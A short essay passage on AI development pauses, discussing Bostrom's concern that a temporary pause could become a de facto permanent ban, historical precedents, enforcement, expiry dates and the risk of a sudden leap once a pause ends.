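Restraint can also last too long. Bostrom warns that a short pause could turn into a "de facto permaban". People could keep postponing the launch because, at each launch date, the immediate risk looks vivid and the benefit still looks distant. A pause could also become permanent even if people's preferences stay consistent. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and by the time they are old, younger people with the same preference have replaced them.

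The recombinant DNA pause ended at the conference its organisers had planned. But Congress has kept renewing its 1996 limit on federal funding for embryo research, which was originally part of a one-year spending law. The renewals may reflect a settled moral view rather than inertia, but they show how long a limit can last when its supporters only have to renew it.

Competition makes permanent restraint unlikely as long as some capable developer remains outside the agreement. Bostrom thinks the risk of permanence is greatest under a tightly enforced global ban, because nobody could continue the work anywhere. Such a ban is also the kind most likely to lower the chance of arrival from 90% to 30%, so the measures that make restraint worthwhile also make it harder to end.

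Governments could reduce this danger by setting an expiry date and stating in advance what evidence would allow development to resume. But if companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, they could make a sudden leap when it ends, which Bostrom thinks might be more dangerous than steady progress. To prevent this, a temporary limit on building the most capable systems would have to cover some of the work that leads up to them, and the broader the limit, the more it resembles the relinquishment that Kurzweil opposed.
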